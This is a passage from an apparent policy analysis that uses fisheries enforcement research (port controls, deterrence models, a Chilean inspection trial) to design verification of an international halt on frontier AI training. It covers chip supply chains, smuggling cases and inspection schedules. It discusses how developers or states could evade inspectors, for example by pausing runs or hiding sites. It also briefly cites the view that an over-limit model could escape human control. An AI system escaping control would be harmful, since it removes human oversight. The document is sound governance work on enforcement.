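The best figures on use are self-reported and come from FAO's *Results of the 2024 questionnaire for the review and assessment* (2025), which covers 61 parties, or 77% of the total. Nearly all require advance requests to enter port, on average 59 hours ahead, and together they receive almost 14,000 a year. Inspection rates for foreign vessels range from 12% in Europe to 93% in the Southwest Pacific.

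Of the surveyed parties that have procedures for refusing entry to a vessel with proven illegal catches, only 24%, or about a dozen countries, have ever refused one. Offenders may be staying away, or officials may seldom look hard enough to get proof, but the survey doesn't show which.

Pew tried to measure the effect by scoring each country's exposure to illegal fish. The average score fell by 6% between 2017 and 2023, from 2.40 to 2.25. But joining the treaty itself lowers a country's score, so some of the improvement is automatic. The part of the score based on which vessels visit fell by only 3%. Tracking data also improved greatly over those years, which makes the comparison less reliable. The data still contain oddities, such as a vessel that seems to have visited Dubai 677 times in one year.

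### Illegal cod in the Barents Sea

Much better evidence comes from the Barents Sea, where Norway and Russia share the world's largest cod stock. Soviet officials used to compare catch reports with deliveries to processing plants. That check stopped working when Russian trawlers began to sell their fish abroad. Norway could send Russia its landing records, but the trawlers then sent their catch to other European ports, often by transferring it to transport ships at sea. Stokke (2009), in *Trade Measures and the Combat of IUU Fishing*, compares one country's port controls to a traffic officer waiting at a single motorway exit.

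*Estimation of total retained catch based on frequency of fishing trips* describes how scientists estimated the hidden catch. They took the number of trips from vessel records, calculated how much fish each ship could hold, and used coastguard inspections to estimate the cod and haddock catch of a typical trip. The estimates exceeded official cod landings for 2002 to 2008 by 15,000 to 166,000 tonnes a year, or 3% to 35%. The method assumes that the fully documented trips were a random sample, which may not be true if the coastguard picked suspicious ships. Russian officials thought the estimates were too high but accepted that the problem was substantial.

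On 1 May 2007 the North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) introduced port controls for its members, which were then the EU, Iceland, Norway, Russia, and Denmark on behalf of the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Before a vessel can land frozen fish in another member's port, the flag State of the vessel that caught the fish must confirm that the catching vessel had enough quota, had reported the catch, was authorised to fish there, and had a satellite track that matched its reports. The port then decides whether to allow the landing, and every member can look up the decision on a website. Ports must inspect a quarter of the landings. By the end of 2009 the system had processed more than 3,700 landings, according to NEAFC (2010).

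The flag State's confirmation is the cleverest part of the scheme, because it makes a lax flag State vouch for each cargo in a statement that other countries can check. Without that requirement, the State could easily ignore a poacher.

Norway estimated the illegal cod catch at more than 100,000 tonnes in 2005 and about 40,000 in 2007. *Actions by the North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission* (Hoydal, 2009) reported that the latest estimate, as of September 2009, was 10,000 tonnes. In *Winning the war on illegal fishing in the Barents Sea* (2013), the Norwegian Ministry of Fisheries and Coastal Affairs announced that a joint analysis with Russia had detected no illegal overfishing for the fourth year running, and called the port controls a major factor.

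The port controls were not the only cause of the fall. Norway's estimate had already dropped to 80,000 tonnes for 2006, before the scheme started. From 2005, Norway and Russia made their vessels report transfers at sea in advance and banned transfers to ships registered outside the NEAFC scheme. WWF (2008) also lists several new bilateral port agreements and voluntary action by the seafood industry. Larger legal quotas later gave crews less reason to cheat, but the quota didn't rise substantially until 2009, after most of the fall had happened. The port controls probably account for a good share of the fall, though nobody can say exactly how much.

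### What happened to the blacklisted ships

In 2005 NEAFC also began shutting blacklisted vessels out of its members' ports. It was targeting ships from non-member countries that caught redfish in the Irminger Sea, between Iceland and Greenland. An EU satellite study had found roughly 30% more vessels there than were reporting.

The list had grown to 26 ships by early 2010, 21 of them fishing vessels and 5 transport ships. Seven had gone for scrap, five were stuck in harbour, two had probably sunk and three had moved to other waters. NEAFC had taken three more off the list. It had recently seen one of the others, but didn't know what had become of the last five. These results are much better than the result for the *Thunder*, which kept fishing for nine years after it was blacklisted.

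NEAFC attributes the difference mainly to the transport ships. The redfish boats depended on a few carriers to collect their catch, and went out of business in 2007 once the carriers could no longer use the region's ports. Hoydal describes one carrier, registered in Panama, that an Icelandic patrol saw taking fish from a blacklisted vessel in June 2006. By September it was drifting off Japan with its cargo, waiting for instructions, and it was eventually sent to Hong Kong. It then picked up a legal cargo in Alaska, but European ports turned it away. When it tried Morocco, the military seized the ship and jailed the crew. It came off the blacklist two years later.

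A carrier's owner has far more to lose than to gain from one illegal load, since most of the owner's business is legal. The companies that assemble, finance and ship AI servers are in a similar position, and they may be easier to deter than a government that badly wants a secret model.

### How illegal fish still gets through

Port controls work badly when a vessel can go elsewhere. Hosch, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *IUU safe havens or PSMA ports*, studied port visits in 2020 and found higher-risk fleets diverting to countries outside the treaty. Some members were also lax, and advanced economies were worse than developing ones at confining foreign vessels to the designated ports.

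A vessel can also avoid port for months by handing its catch to a carrier and refuelling from a tanker. The treaty also covers those support ships. But a carrier may mix legal and illegal fish from many boats, so inspectors need a record of every transfer to tell them apart.

Another gap is that the treaty exempts container ships if the fish on board has already been landed. Illegal fish that gets through one lenient port can then travel by container without facing the treaty's checks. Only 56% of the countries in FAO's survey have procedures to check whether fish in containers has been landed before.

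These problems are worse when countries don't share what they know. Only 61% of them send inspection results to the vessel's flag State. FAO has run a global exchange system since 2023, but Pew reports that countries do not yet make full use of its confidential reporting system. Port officials may therefore not know that an arriving ship had a bad inspection in another country.

### The ports of the chip industry

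AI chips pass through far fewer hands than fish. Factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, and the machines for the finest circuits use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. The table shows who controls each step, based mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten, and gives examples of checks a halt could require.

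| Step | Who controls it | What they could check or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) alone | Refuse machines and servicing to factories that keep inspectors out |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) makes almost all advanced processors | Count wafers and reject unapproved designs |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States) | Compare memory sold with AI chips made |
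| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Enter each finished chip in the register and hold it until the buyer is approved |
| Customs | Every country | Stop chips whose serial numbers don't match the declared buyer |
| Cloud providers | Five companies own most of the tracked capacity | Identify customers and refuse large training runs |

The first four steps look much easier to control than the world's ports. Treaty members alone have designated almost 700 ports, while a company that TSMC turns away has no comparable factory to go to. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre would be technically sufficient, because in the worst case governments could stop production. Stopping production would be costly, since TSMC also makes processors for phones and ordinary computers on the same production lines.

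Inspectors could also check one company's records against another's. An H100 has five stacks of memory, so a million H100s need 5 million stacks. If the memory makers had sold 5.5 million and the packaging plant reported a million chips, the other 500,000 stacks would be enough for another 100,000 chips. To hide those chips, someone would have to falsify the records of at least two companies, probably in different countries.

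NEAFC's confirmation rule would also be worth copying. Before the packaging plant released an order, the buyer's government would have to confirm that the buyer was on the register, its data centre was open to inspectors, and all its earlier chips were accounted for and responding to location checks. If the chips later disappeared, that government would be on record as having made a false statement.

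Control over supply could also change which chips people can buy. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest starting work early on chips that can do inference but not training. If factories made only those, new chips would add much less risk. But engineers would have to make sure nobody could adapt them for training, which is hard when the two tasks use the same arithmetic.

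### Gaps in the supply chain

TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, but the Chinese company SMIC also makes AI chips in large numbers for Huawei, using older lithography machines and less efficient production. China is also trying to replace ASML's lithography machines with its own. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated the right light but had not yet produced working chips. A halt would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories too, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose stopping production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track.

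They consider secret factories for frontier chips infeasible for now because the plants are so large and complex. If dangerous models came to need fewer or simpler chips, a secret factory would become more practical, but it would still be easier to find than the small data centre it supplied.

A more immediate danger is a customer who lies to an honest factory. TSMC had been barred from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, but in 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. TSMC had apparently made more than 2 million of them for a front company. It knew exactly how many chips it had made but was wrong about who they were for. If TSMC had been required to track where every chip ended up, it would probably have noticed the problem well before it had made 2 million.

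Small thefts would be harder to notice. About 60 processors the size of an H100 fit on one wafer, so 1,000 of them need about two dozen wafers, allowing for defects. Factories move wafers in boxes of 25. Someone who recorded one box of good wafers as scrap could supply enough chips for a month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP, if they also had the memory and packaging for them. A month-long run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a thousand boxes.

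Controlling supply also raises a political problem, because the companies at the first four steps are nearly all in the United States or in places that depend on it for security. Stokke notes that many developing countries object to environmental trade measures in general because the measures' force depends on the size of a state's home market, which favours states that are already powerful. China could make a similar complaint about chip controls. It might insist on having its own inspectors at TSMC, and Taiwan, which China claims but doesn't govern, would have strong reasons to refuse.

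### How many chips smugglers have moved

American export controls provide the best evidence of how many chips are diverted after they leave the factory. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on scattered reports and court records, which miss the most careful smugglers.

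If those chips were all H100s, 140,000 would be about 0.7% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A leak that small would be a success in fisheries enforcement. Norway still estimated 10,000 tonnes of illegal cod in 2009, about 2% of the legal catch. But 140,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in seven months.

Recent prosecutions involve much more than the $13.4 million of shipments that C4ADS traced. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

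In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China. The accused allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors, as the *Thunder*'s crew had done with removable name plates. The inspectors could have exposed the dummies at once by requiring each machine to sign a random number.

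These cases don't show how many chips would leak during a halt. At present a buyer in most countries can legally order thousands of chips and quietly resell them, and few officials check where the chips go. In 2025 the United States had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, whereas members of the port treaty carry out more than 22,000 inspections a year. China has also had no reason to help enforce American rules. If China had signed the halt, and there were a register and confirmation of every sale, private smugglers should get far fewer chips.

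On the other hand, scarce chips would be worth much more, and a cheating government could smuggle them itself. Its own customs officers would let them through, and diplomatic cargo is immune from search. Koopmanschap and Barten expect theft in transit to get easier as the number of chips needed falls, though they see no particular size at which tracking would stop working.

### A finished model doesn't need a port

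Port checks catch illegal fishing after it has happened. The fish in the hold are evidence, and the owner earns nothing until somebody unloads them. A trained model has none of these properties. Its owner can copy it any number of times, and a model with 100 billion weights fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

The owner doesn't have to sell the model either. A company could use it to write software or design better models, and an army could use it to plan attacks, all inside the building where it was trained. A model of this size runs on about four H100s, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 could run 250 copies as soon as it finished training the model.

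Cloud providers can refuse to host an illegal model. That would hurt a company that wanted millions of paying customers but do little against a government that wanted the model for itself. The equivalent of a port check therefore has to come before training, when the developer still needs chips.

Controlling the supply of chips is less precise than inspecting catches in port. An inspector who finds undersized cod in a hold has proof of an offence, but a crate of AI chips looks the same whether the buyer plans to serve customers or break the halt. Governments would have to restrict every buyer, including honest ones, or trust inspectors to deal with misuse later. A smuggled chip also has to get past customs only once, whereas a trawler with forged papers has to get past port inspectors on every trip.

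### How long existing chips would last

Fishing boats need fuel every few weeks, but a data centre with its own power supply can keep running for years without new chips. Companies usually write off AI servers after about six years, largely because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. During a halt there might be no newer servers, so owners would keep using their old chips until they broke.

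Meta published figures on how often that happens. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days from faults in the chips or their memory. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year. The true rate is probably lower, because a restart or repair fixes many faults.

At 9% a year, half the chips would still work after seven years and a tenth after 24. A hidden cluster that can't replace its losses therefore has a limited amount of computation left in it. If *N* is the number of H100s at the start, *R* is the FLOP that one performs in a year, and λ is the failure rate, the most the cluster can ever do is

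*N* × *R* / λ.

With *R* = 1.26 × 10²² FLOP (40% of peak) and λ = 0.094, the continuous equivalent of 9% a year, this comes to about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP per original chip. A cluster of fewer than about 7,500 H100s would wear out before it completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the chips failed at a third of that rate, the minimum would be about 2,400. Either way, cutting off supply would permanently prevent small hidden sites from reaching the highest proposed limits. It would do almost nothing to enforce the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, which eight H100s could eventually reach.

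These figures assume that training methods stay the same. If efficiency kept tripling every year, then after seven years the surviving half of a hidden cluster would have about a thousand times the effective training capacity that the whole cluster had at the start. Supply controls would then work only if the MIRI draft's restrictions on research also worked.

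## Setting inspection rates and penalties

Supply controls can't stop someone who already has enough chips for a forbidden run. The parties to a halt would also have to convince that person that the run wasn't worth the risk, which depends on how often inspectors catch violators and what violators then lose. Fisheries researchers have studied both questions, as well as why many people obey rules they could profitably break.

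### How large a penalty has to be

In the standard model of deterrence, which the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, an operator weighs the gain from breaking a rule, *G*, against the total loss if caught, *L*. If *p* is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the operator, a rational operator complies when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

If *p* is 7%, *L* has to exceed *G* / 0.07, or about 14 times the gain. *L* includes the illegal gain if the authorities take it back. A skipper who poaches fish worth $10,000, and loses the fish if caught, would therefore have to lose about another $133,000. The multiple is 100 at a probability of 1% and 2 at a probability of 50%.

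Inspections are expensive and fines are cheap to impose, so under the model, rare inspections with enormous fines seem best. Kuperan and Sutinen (1998), in *Blue Water Crime*, explain that this doesn't work in fisheries because courts won't impose penalties that look out of proportion to the offence. In the groundfish fishery of the northeastern United States in the 1980s, flagrant violators grossed about $15,000 per trip, and typical fines were $3,000 to $15,000. The odds of being caught breaking a fishing rule are usually below 1%, so deterring these violators would take a fine of around $1.5 million under the model. Yet between 50% and 90% of fishers normally comply, so something besides the expected fine must influence them.

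### What fishers said about their own violations

Kuperan and Sutinen interviewed 318 trawler fishermen in Malaysia, where trawlers must stay at least five miles from the coast. About three-quarters admitted breaking this rule. Those who stood to earn more inshore were more likely to fish there and did so on more days. The researchers also asked each man to estimate his chances of detection, arrest, prosecution and conviction. These estimates helped explain how often a man broke the rule, but not whether he broke it at all.

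The weak result for detection may be partly because men who poach more see more patrols, and so estimate a higher chance of detection. Men in Terengganu put that chance at 45% on average and fished illegally on 102 days, while men in East Johor put it at 27% and fished illegally on 8 days. The Terengganu men also reported more than four times as many patrol sightings. The analysis also omits fines, because 38% of the men didn't answer the question about them.

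Eggert and Lokina (2008), in *Regulatory Compliance in Lake Victoria Fisheries*, asked 459 Tanzanian skippers similar questions about a minimum mesh size for nets. On average, the skippers put the chance of detection at 37%, of arrest after detection at 58%, of going to court after arrest at 50%, and of a guilty verdict in court at 65%. The product is 7%, so the multiple of 14 applies to this fishery.

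Of the skippers, 45% said they had not broken the rule in the past year, and 47% said they had broken it in some months. The occasional violators cheated less if they often saw officials, and more if cheating paid well or they thought many others were doing it. Fear of punishment and social influences both seem to matter, since removing either the deterrence factors or the social ones from Eggert and Lokina's statistical model reduced the share of variation it explained from 35% to 28% or less.

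The remaining 8% used illegal nets nearly all year and accounted for 30% of the violations. Neither the deterrence factors nor the social ones seemed to affect them, but the group contained only about 37 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result also has a simple explanation that fits Becker's model: 93% of them had avoided court after an arrest by paying a bribe, and a large official penalty doesn't deter people who expect to avoid it.

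Bribery also weakened deterrence for honest skippers. Among those who hadn't broken the rule that year, 23% had paid bribes after an arrest to avoid the trouble of going to court. If inspectors punish innocent operators with probability *r*, complying reduces the risk of punishment only by *p* − *r*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *r*) × *L* > *G*. With a 50% chance of punishment for violators and 10% for innocent operators, the loss has to be more than 2.5 times the gain, instead of more than twice the gain. Many false accusations would weaken deterrence in a halt in the same way.

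An earlier study by Furlong (1991) suggests that the likelihood of detection deters violations more than the severity of penalties does. Eggert and Lokina report that the Canadian fishers Furlong studied responded most to the likelihood of detection, and that fines deterred them more than other penalties did. Kuperan and Sutinen report that the same study found no statistically significant effect of penalties on violation rates. Both summaries can be right if fines were the strongest of several weak deterrents.

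### How much inspectors miss

Fishers' guesses about detection could be badly wrong, so a measurement would help. In *Improving detectability of illegal fishing activities across supply chains*, Oyanedel, Gelcich and colleagues (2025) analysed 77,820 inspections that Chile's fisheries service, Sernapesca, carried out on land from 2014 to 2020. They report an overall detectability of 7%, which is the share of inspections that found a violation, not a violator's chance of getting caught. They estimate that a violation was present in 34% of inspections, and that inspectors found it in 18% of those cases.

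The 18% chance of detection applies only to violators who are inspected. If every violator were inspected, the loss would have to be 5.6 times the gain. If only one in ten were, the chance of detection would fall to 1.8% and the loss would have to be 56 times the gain.

Nobody recorded the violations that inspectors missed, so Oyanedel and colleagues had to infer them. They assumed that the species and the type of rule affect only whether a violation occurs, while the type of business, the region, the year and inspection methods affect only whether inspectors detect it. If restaurants break the rules more often than fishers do, their estimates would wrongly show restaurants as easier to catch.

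With that caution, restaurants had the highest detection rate but received only 2% of the inspections, while small-scale fishers received 41%. Restaurants stay in one place and keep stock on the premises. They may also have seen little need to hide anything, in which case they would start hiding violations if inspections became more frequent. Inspectors found more violations when they stayed longer but fewer when they came in larger teams, possibly because people noticed a large team coming.

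The US Coast Guard judges its fisheries work by the share of boarded vessels that have no significant violation. Its target is 97%, and it reported between 95% and 99% every year from 2000 to 2008. King, Porter and Price (2009), in *Reassessing the Value of U.S. Coast Guard At-Sea Fishery Enforcement*, argue that these figures mostly reflect failure to detect violations. Fishers told them that they can see a fast-approaching vessel on radar from up to 40 miles away, and crews warn one another by radio. Those who are cheating have time to stop, so the boarding party finds no violation.

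Comparing the rates of detected and estimated violations is fairer than comparing the totals, because the Coast Guard boards vessels on only a small fraction of fishing days. King and colleagues compare an estimated 3,100 violations a year in one fishery with the 167 that the Coast Guard detected in all American fisheries, which exaggerates the problem. The Coast Guard found significant violations in 3.4% of boardings, whereas fishers thought that boats in the northeastern groundfish fishery broke some rule on 10% of days at sea, and enforcement staff thought 28%. Some of the gap comes from minor violations, and the survey answers are opinions, but the Coast Guard says it targets suspicious vessels, so its rate should be higher than average, not several times lower.

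The target may have made things worse, since a boarding party that searched hard and found more violations would have made the programme look less successful. Only 28% of the violations that the Coast Guard reported led to a serious penalty, and the average financial penalty was $7,153. The programme spent about $2.4 million for each significant violation it detected.

### The Chilean hake trial

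The best evidence on how to schedule inspections comes from *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), which reports a randomised trial run with Sernapesca, Chile's fisheries agency. Chile bans the catch and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. The fishing villages are scattered and hard to police, so Sernapesca inspected the street markets where vendors sell the fish. Vendors there move between neighbourhoods in fixed groups, called circuits, on set days of the week.

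The trial covered 106 circuits in central Chile in September 2015. The researchers randomly chose 83 of them for inspections. In 39 of these, inspectors came on a fixed schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, and in the other 44 they came on varying days. The researchers scheduled one visit a week in 49 circuits and two in 34. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. In some areas, with or without inspections, Sernapesca used letters, flyers and posters to ask consumers not to buy hake that month.

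To find out what the inspectors missed, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. Most were women aged 40 to 50, like the typical customer. They made about 900 visits without knowing which treatment a market had received, and they asked for hake even when none was on display. The inspectors didn't know about the study.

Sales fell by 36 percentage points even in the comparison markets, so the table shows how much further they fell under each treatment. The schedule and frequency rows divide the same 83 circuits in two ways.

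| Treatment | Circuits | Additional fall in stalls selling any hake | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | 39 | 6 points | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | 44 | 19 points | $4.51 |
| One visit a week | 49 | 16 points | $4.13 |
| Two visits a week | 34 | 7 points | $17.79 |
| Consumer campaign only | 14 | 13 points | $4.98 |

Unpredictable visits cost about 10% more because inspectors had to be available for longer, but they worked much better. The 19-point effect is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 38 points. The difference between the two schedules is statistically significant (*p* = 0.036), and the reason is fairly clear. Under a fixed schedule, vendors sold hake in the markets and on the days that inspectors never visited.

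The shoppers also discovered how vendors cheated during inspections. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put fresh hake on ice and said it dated from August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine anyone for it. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding or "freezing" it, compared with none in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one.

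Inspections cut sales of fresh hake on open display by 18 points. When hidden and frozen fish are included, the effect falls to 13 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Sernapesca's own records would not have shown the difference.

### What each visit teaches a violator

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain these results with a model in which a vendor chooses each day between three options:

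- selling openly, which is worth *v* − *e*Ω
- selling secretly, which is worth *v* − *c* − *e*(1 − *g*)Ω
- not selling, which is worth nothing.

Here *v* is the profit from selling, Ω is the fine, and *c* is the cost of hiding the fish. *e* is the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit that day, and *g* is the chance that hiding the fish prevents a fine. Every visit raises *e*, which discourages selling. But it also raises *g*, because the vendor sees where inspectors look and which excuses they accept.

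In the researchers' simulations, an average vendor has *v* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and Ω = 18, and *g* can rise to 0.7. Before learning to hide the fish, this vendor stops selling when the chance of an inspection exceeds 1/18, or 5.6%. Once *g* reaches 0.7, the vendor stops only when the chance exceeds 0.9 / (18 × 0.3), or 16.7%, so learning to hide the fish triples the inspection rate needed to deter the vendor.

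More frequent visits speed up both effects. In the simulations, they reduce sales faster at first, do worse from about day 12 to day 24 as vendors learn to hide the fish, and then do better again. The trial may have measured the middle stage, since twice-weekly visits had less effect than weekly ones, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.28). The trial gives no sign that the second weekly visit helped, but it doesn't establish that fewer visits work better. For a halt that lasts for years, the model's long-run results matter more, and they show greater deterrence with more frequent inspections.

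### Legitimacy and what others are doing

The consumer campaign cut hake sales about as much as the inspections did overall, and no vendor in the areas that received only the campaign hid or froze fish. It worked by reducing what vendors gained from selling hake. A secret AI model has no customers to persuade, but a government or company would gain less from a forbidden run if the best engineers refused to work on it.

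Fishers' views of a rule also seem to affect whether they obey it, though the evidence is mixed. In Tanzania, skippers who thought the mesh rule was fair were more likely to comply. In Malaysia, fishers who thought the zoning rule benefited everyone complied more, but those who thought the government was right to impose it complied less. Kuperan and Sutinen suggest that poachers have good reason to support a rule that keeps other fishers out.

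The results for peer behaviour are more consistent. In both countries, fishers who thought cheating was common cheated more. Some may have been making excuses, since people who break a rule have a motive to say that everybody does. But Kuperan and Sutinen argue that compliance can break down if a few flagrant violators go unpunished, because others conclude that the rule is unfair and useless.

Governments in a halt would probably react even more strongly than fishers to suspected cheating, because a fisher who obeys while others cheat loses some income, while a government in that position might fear for its security. Inspections that show a rival is complying reduce that fear and make a secret run seem less beneficial. This is a reason to inspect even governments that nobody suspects.

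The perceived gain also depends on what leaders believe about AI. If they agreed with MIRI that a model above the limit would probably escape human control and kill everyone, including them, they would see no gain in building it and wouldn't need a penalty to deter them. If they thought it would give them a decisive military advantage, hardly any penalty would be enough. Evidence that convinced them of the danger could therefore improve compliance more than harsher penalties would.

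### What a company could lose

A company that broke a halt could lose money, chips, customers and its licence to operate. At the H100 price given earlier, seizing 100,000 chips would cost it roughly $3 billion. If it expected a forbidden model to earn $50 billion and the chance of punishment was 50%, the total loss would have to exceed $100 billion to deter it, which is more than most companies could pay. Because bankruptcy limits the penalty, the model could do more harm than the company could be made to pay for.

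Prison sentences would help with this, because the executives who approve a run personally receive only part of the gain. Rewards for informants would raise the chance of detection instead.

Punishing one company may deter others. In a study of pollution control, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a fine on one plant affected other plants under the same regulator nearly as strongly as the plant that paid it. AI companies would presumably watch the first case closely too. But there would be few cases, so regulators who let the first violator off lightly might not get another chance to establish a reputation for strictness.

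Heavier penalties can also lower *p*, which Becker's formula treats as fixed. Heyes (1994) points out that companies can invest in "uninspectability", or making themselves harder to inspect. A company facing a larger penalty has more reason to do this. If doubling the penalty leads it to conceal its work well enough to halve the chance of detection, the expected penalty is unchanged and inspectors know less.

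### What a State could lose

Other countries can't collect a fine from a government that refuses to pay. They could restrict trade, cut off its supply of chips, declare the halt over and resume their own training runs, or use force, as the MIRI draft allows. All of these responses also hurt the countries that use them, so a government might reasonably doubt that those countries would follow through.

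As with the Tanzanian skippers, several things have to happen before the violator loses anything. Somebody has to detect the run, prove it to the other parties, get them to agree on a response, and make sure they carry it out. Better sensors improve only the first step. If each step has a 70% chance of success, the overall chance is 24%, so the loss has to be more than four times the gain to deter a violation.

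Default penalties would make the later steps more certain. The parties could agree, for example, that chip deliveries to a country stop automatically if it hasn't explained a serious discrepancy within two weeks, and resume only when the other parties are satisfied. The accused government then couldn't avoid the penalty by delaying a vote. The penalty would have to be mild enough that the parties could tolerate imposing it by mistake.

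The response should also grow with the size of the violation. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and Eggert and Lokina give it as a reason not to punish minor fishing offences severely. If a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP brought the same military response as one of 10²⁷, a government that had exceeded the limit would have no reason to stop at the smaller run.

Even a well-designed penalty might not deter a government that thinks it is losing. Eggert and Lokina were surprised to find that skippers who avoided risk in an experiment were more likely to break the mesh rule. They suggest that these skippers were so poor that an ordinary legal catch would not meet their needs, so they gambled on an illegal one. A government that expected its rival to dominate it might gamble for a similar reason. The gamble would be less attractive if the halt gave that government benefits, such as security guarantees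 or access to shared AI services, that the other parties could withdraw if it cheated.

If a government is convinced that a secret model would bring it lasting dominance, probably no penalty could match the gain it expects. The parties could still deter governments that expect to gain less, which may be most of them.

### Random checks and undisclosed methods

Surprise visits at random times would be less useful in a data centre than in a fish market. Foreign inspectors need to get visas and arrange travel, and even a challenge inspection under the MIRI draft can come with 24 hours' warning. The owner of a training run can save its progress and stop it within minutes. Inspectors would then find the chips doing permitted work, as the Coast Guard finds fishers obeying the rules.

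Sampling continuous records afterwards, as analysts do with footage from Australian fishing boats, avoids this problem. The two governments could each submit a secret number before the draw, and the sum would decide which records to check, so neither side could predict or control the choice. This would also help against leaks. Malaysian fishermen told Kuperan and Sutinen of rumours that insiders warned certain boats about patrols, though the researchers had no evidence for this.

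Random inspections don't make up for too few inspectors. Suppose inspectors can visit two markets on a combined 20% of days. If they divide the visits equally, each market has a 10% chance of a visit, which is too low to deter the practised vendor in the earlier example. If they spend all their time in one market, they can stop sales there but not in the other. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak therefore find that targeting can be the better long-run policy when inspectors are scarce. Targeting wouldn't work for a halt, because a developer would train at the site that inspectors ignored. A halt would need enough inspections to deter a violation at every site.

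The trial also supports keeping some inspection methods secret. Vendors learned from each visit, and the information seems to have spread, since about 4% of vendors in uninspected markets near inspected ones also began hiding or freezing hake. Inspectors verifying a halt could publish the FLOP limit, their rights of access and the standard of proof, but keep secret which records they would examine and how large a discrepancy would prompt further questions. They might also save their least-known methods for the most serious suspicions, because using a method reveals something about it.

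But secrecy has limits between governments. Each side's engineers would need to examine any equipment before allowing it into their data centres, and its intelligence services would try to learn whatever else they could about how the checks work. It is also hard to punish a violation using secret evidence, because other countries may not believe it. A check that would fail as soon as the data centre's owner understood it can supplement other checks, but the parties shouldn't depend on it.

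A version of mystery shopping could help measure what the checks miss. With the host government's consent, a small authorised team could move some chips or mislabel a job without telling the inspectors. The share of these tests that inspectors detected would be a better estimate of *p* than the share of sites that passed inspection. It would probably still be too high, since a test team wouldn't have the resources of a State trying to deceive everyone.

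### Stopping a run before it finishes

A developer can keep a copy of a finished model whatever the penalty, so the verifier has to catch a run early as well as reliably. An annual audit of every chip's records could have a nearly 100% chance of detecting a forbidden run and still come too late to stop the developer from finishing the model.

The ability to stop runs also makes deterrence easier. If *s* is the chance that the verifier stops a run before it finishes, the violator can expect to gain only (1 − *s*) × *G*. If *F* is the penalty on top of losing the run, the condition for compliance becomes

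*p* × *F* > (1 − *s*) × *G*.

If a violator has a 90% chance of being punished and the verifier can't stop the run, the penalty has to be 1.1 times the gain to deter the violation. If the verifier can also stop 80% of runs, the penalty only has to be 0.22 times the gain. Being able to stop runs therefore helps a lot when the gain exceeds any penalty the parties would realistically impose.

With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes long enough that even a monthly review of records would leave time to confirm a violation and act. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the same chips would finish within hours, before any committee could respond, so the parties would need automatic limits, such as slow links between groups of chips.

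As the case of the *Thunder* showed, finding a violator doesn't guarantee that enforcers can stop the violation. The Maritime Executive's *Audit* reports that the Coast Guard catches only about a fifth of illegal fishing suspects and spent 4% of its mission hours on fisheries enforcement in 2023–24.

At a declared data centre, resident inspectors could have the power to disconnect a suspicious group of chips for a few hours while the owner explained what the chips were doing. Mistakes would interrupt services people depend on, so the agreement should say how much evidence inspectors need and who pays if they are wrong. At an undeclared site, no inspectors would be present, and a government that hid the site is unlikely to let them in before the run is over. The parties would have to rely mainly on the threat of penalties for hidden sites, even though violators have the best chance of escaping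 detection there.

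## Deciding whether the evidence shows compliance

In most months, inspectors would probably report finding no forbidden run. The parties would then have to decide whether nobody was cheating or the search had missed something. Fisheries authorities have made the same judgement about a ban on large driftnets for three decades, and their experience shows several ways to get it wrong.

### What a clean search is worth

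A search that finds no cheating should lower suspicion, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. If 1,000 countries each have a 10% chance of cheating, about 100 will cheat and 900 will comply. If a search detects 90% of cheats and never accuses an honest country, 910 countries pass and 10 of those are cheating, so the chance that a country that passes is cheating falls from 10% to about 1%. If the search detects only half of the cheats, 950 countries pass and 50 of those are cheating, so the chance falls only to about 5%.

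In general, if *q* is the suspicion beforehand and *d* is the detection probability, the suspicion after a clean search is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

| Suspicion before the search | After a search with 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% | 1% |

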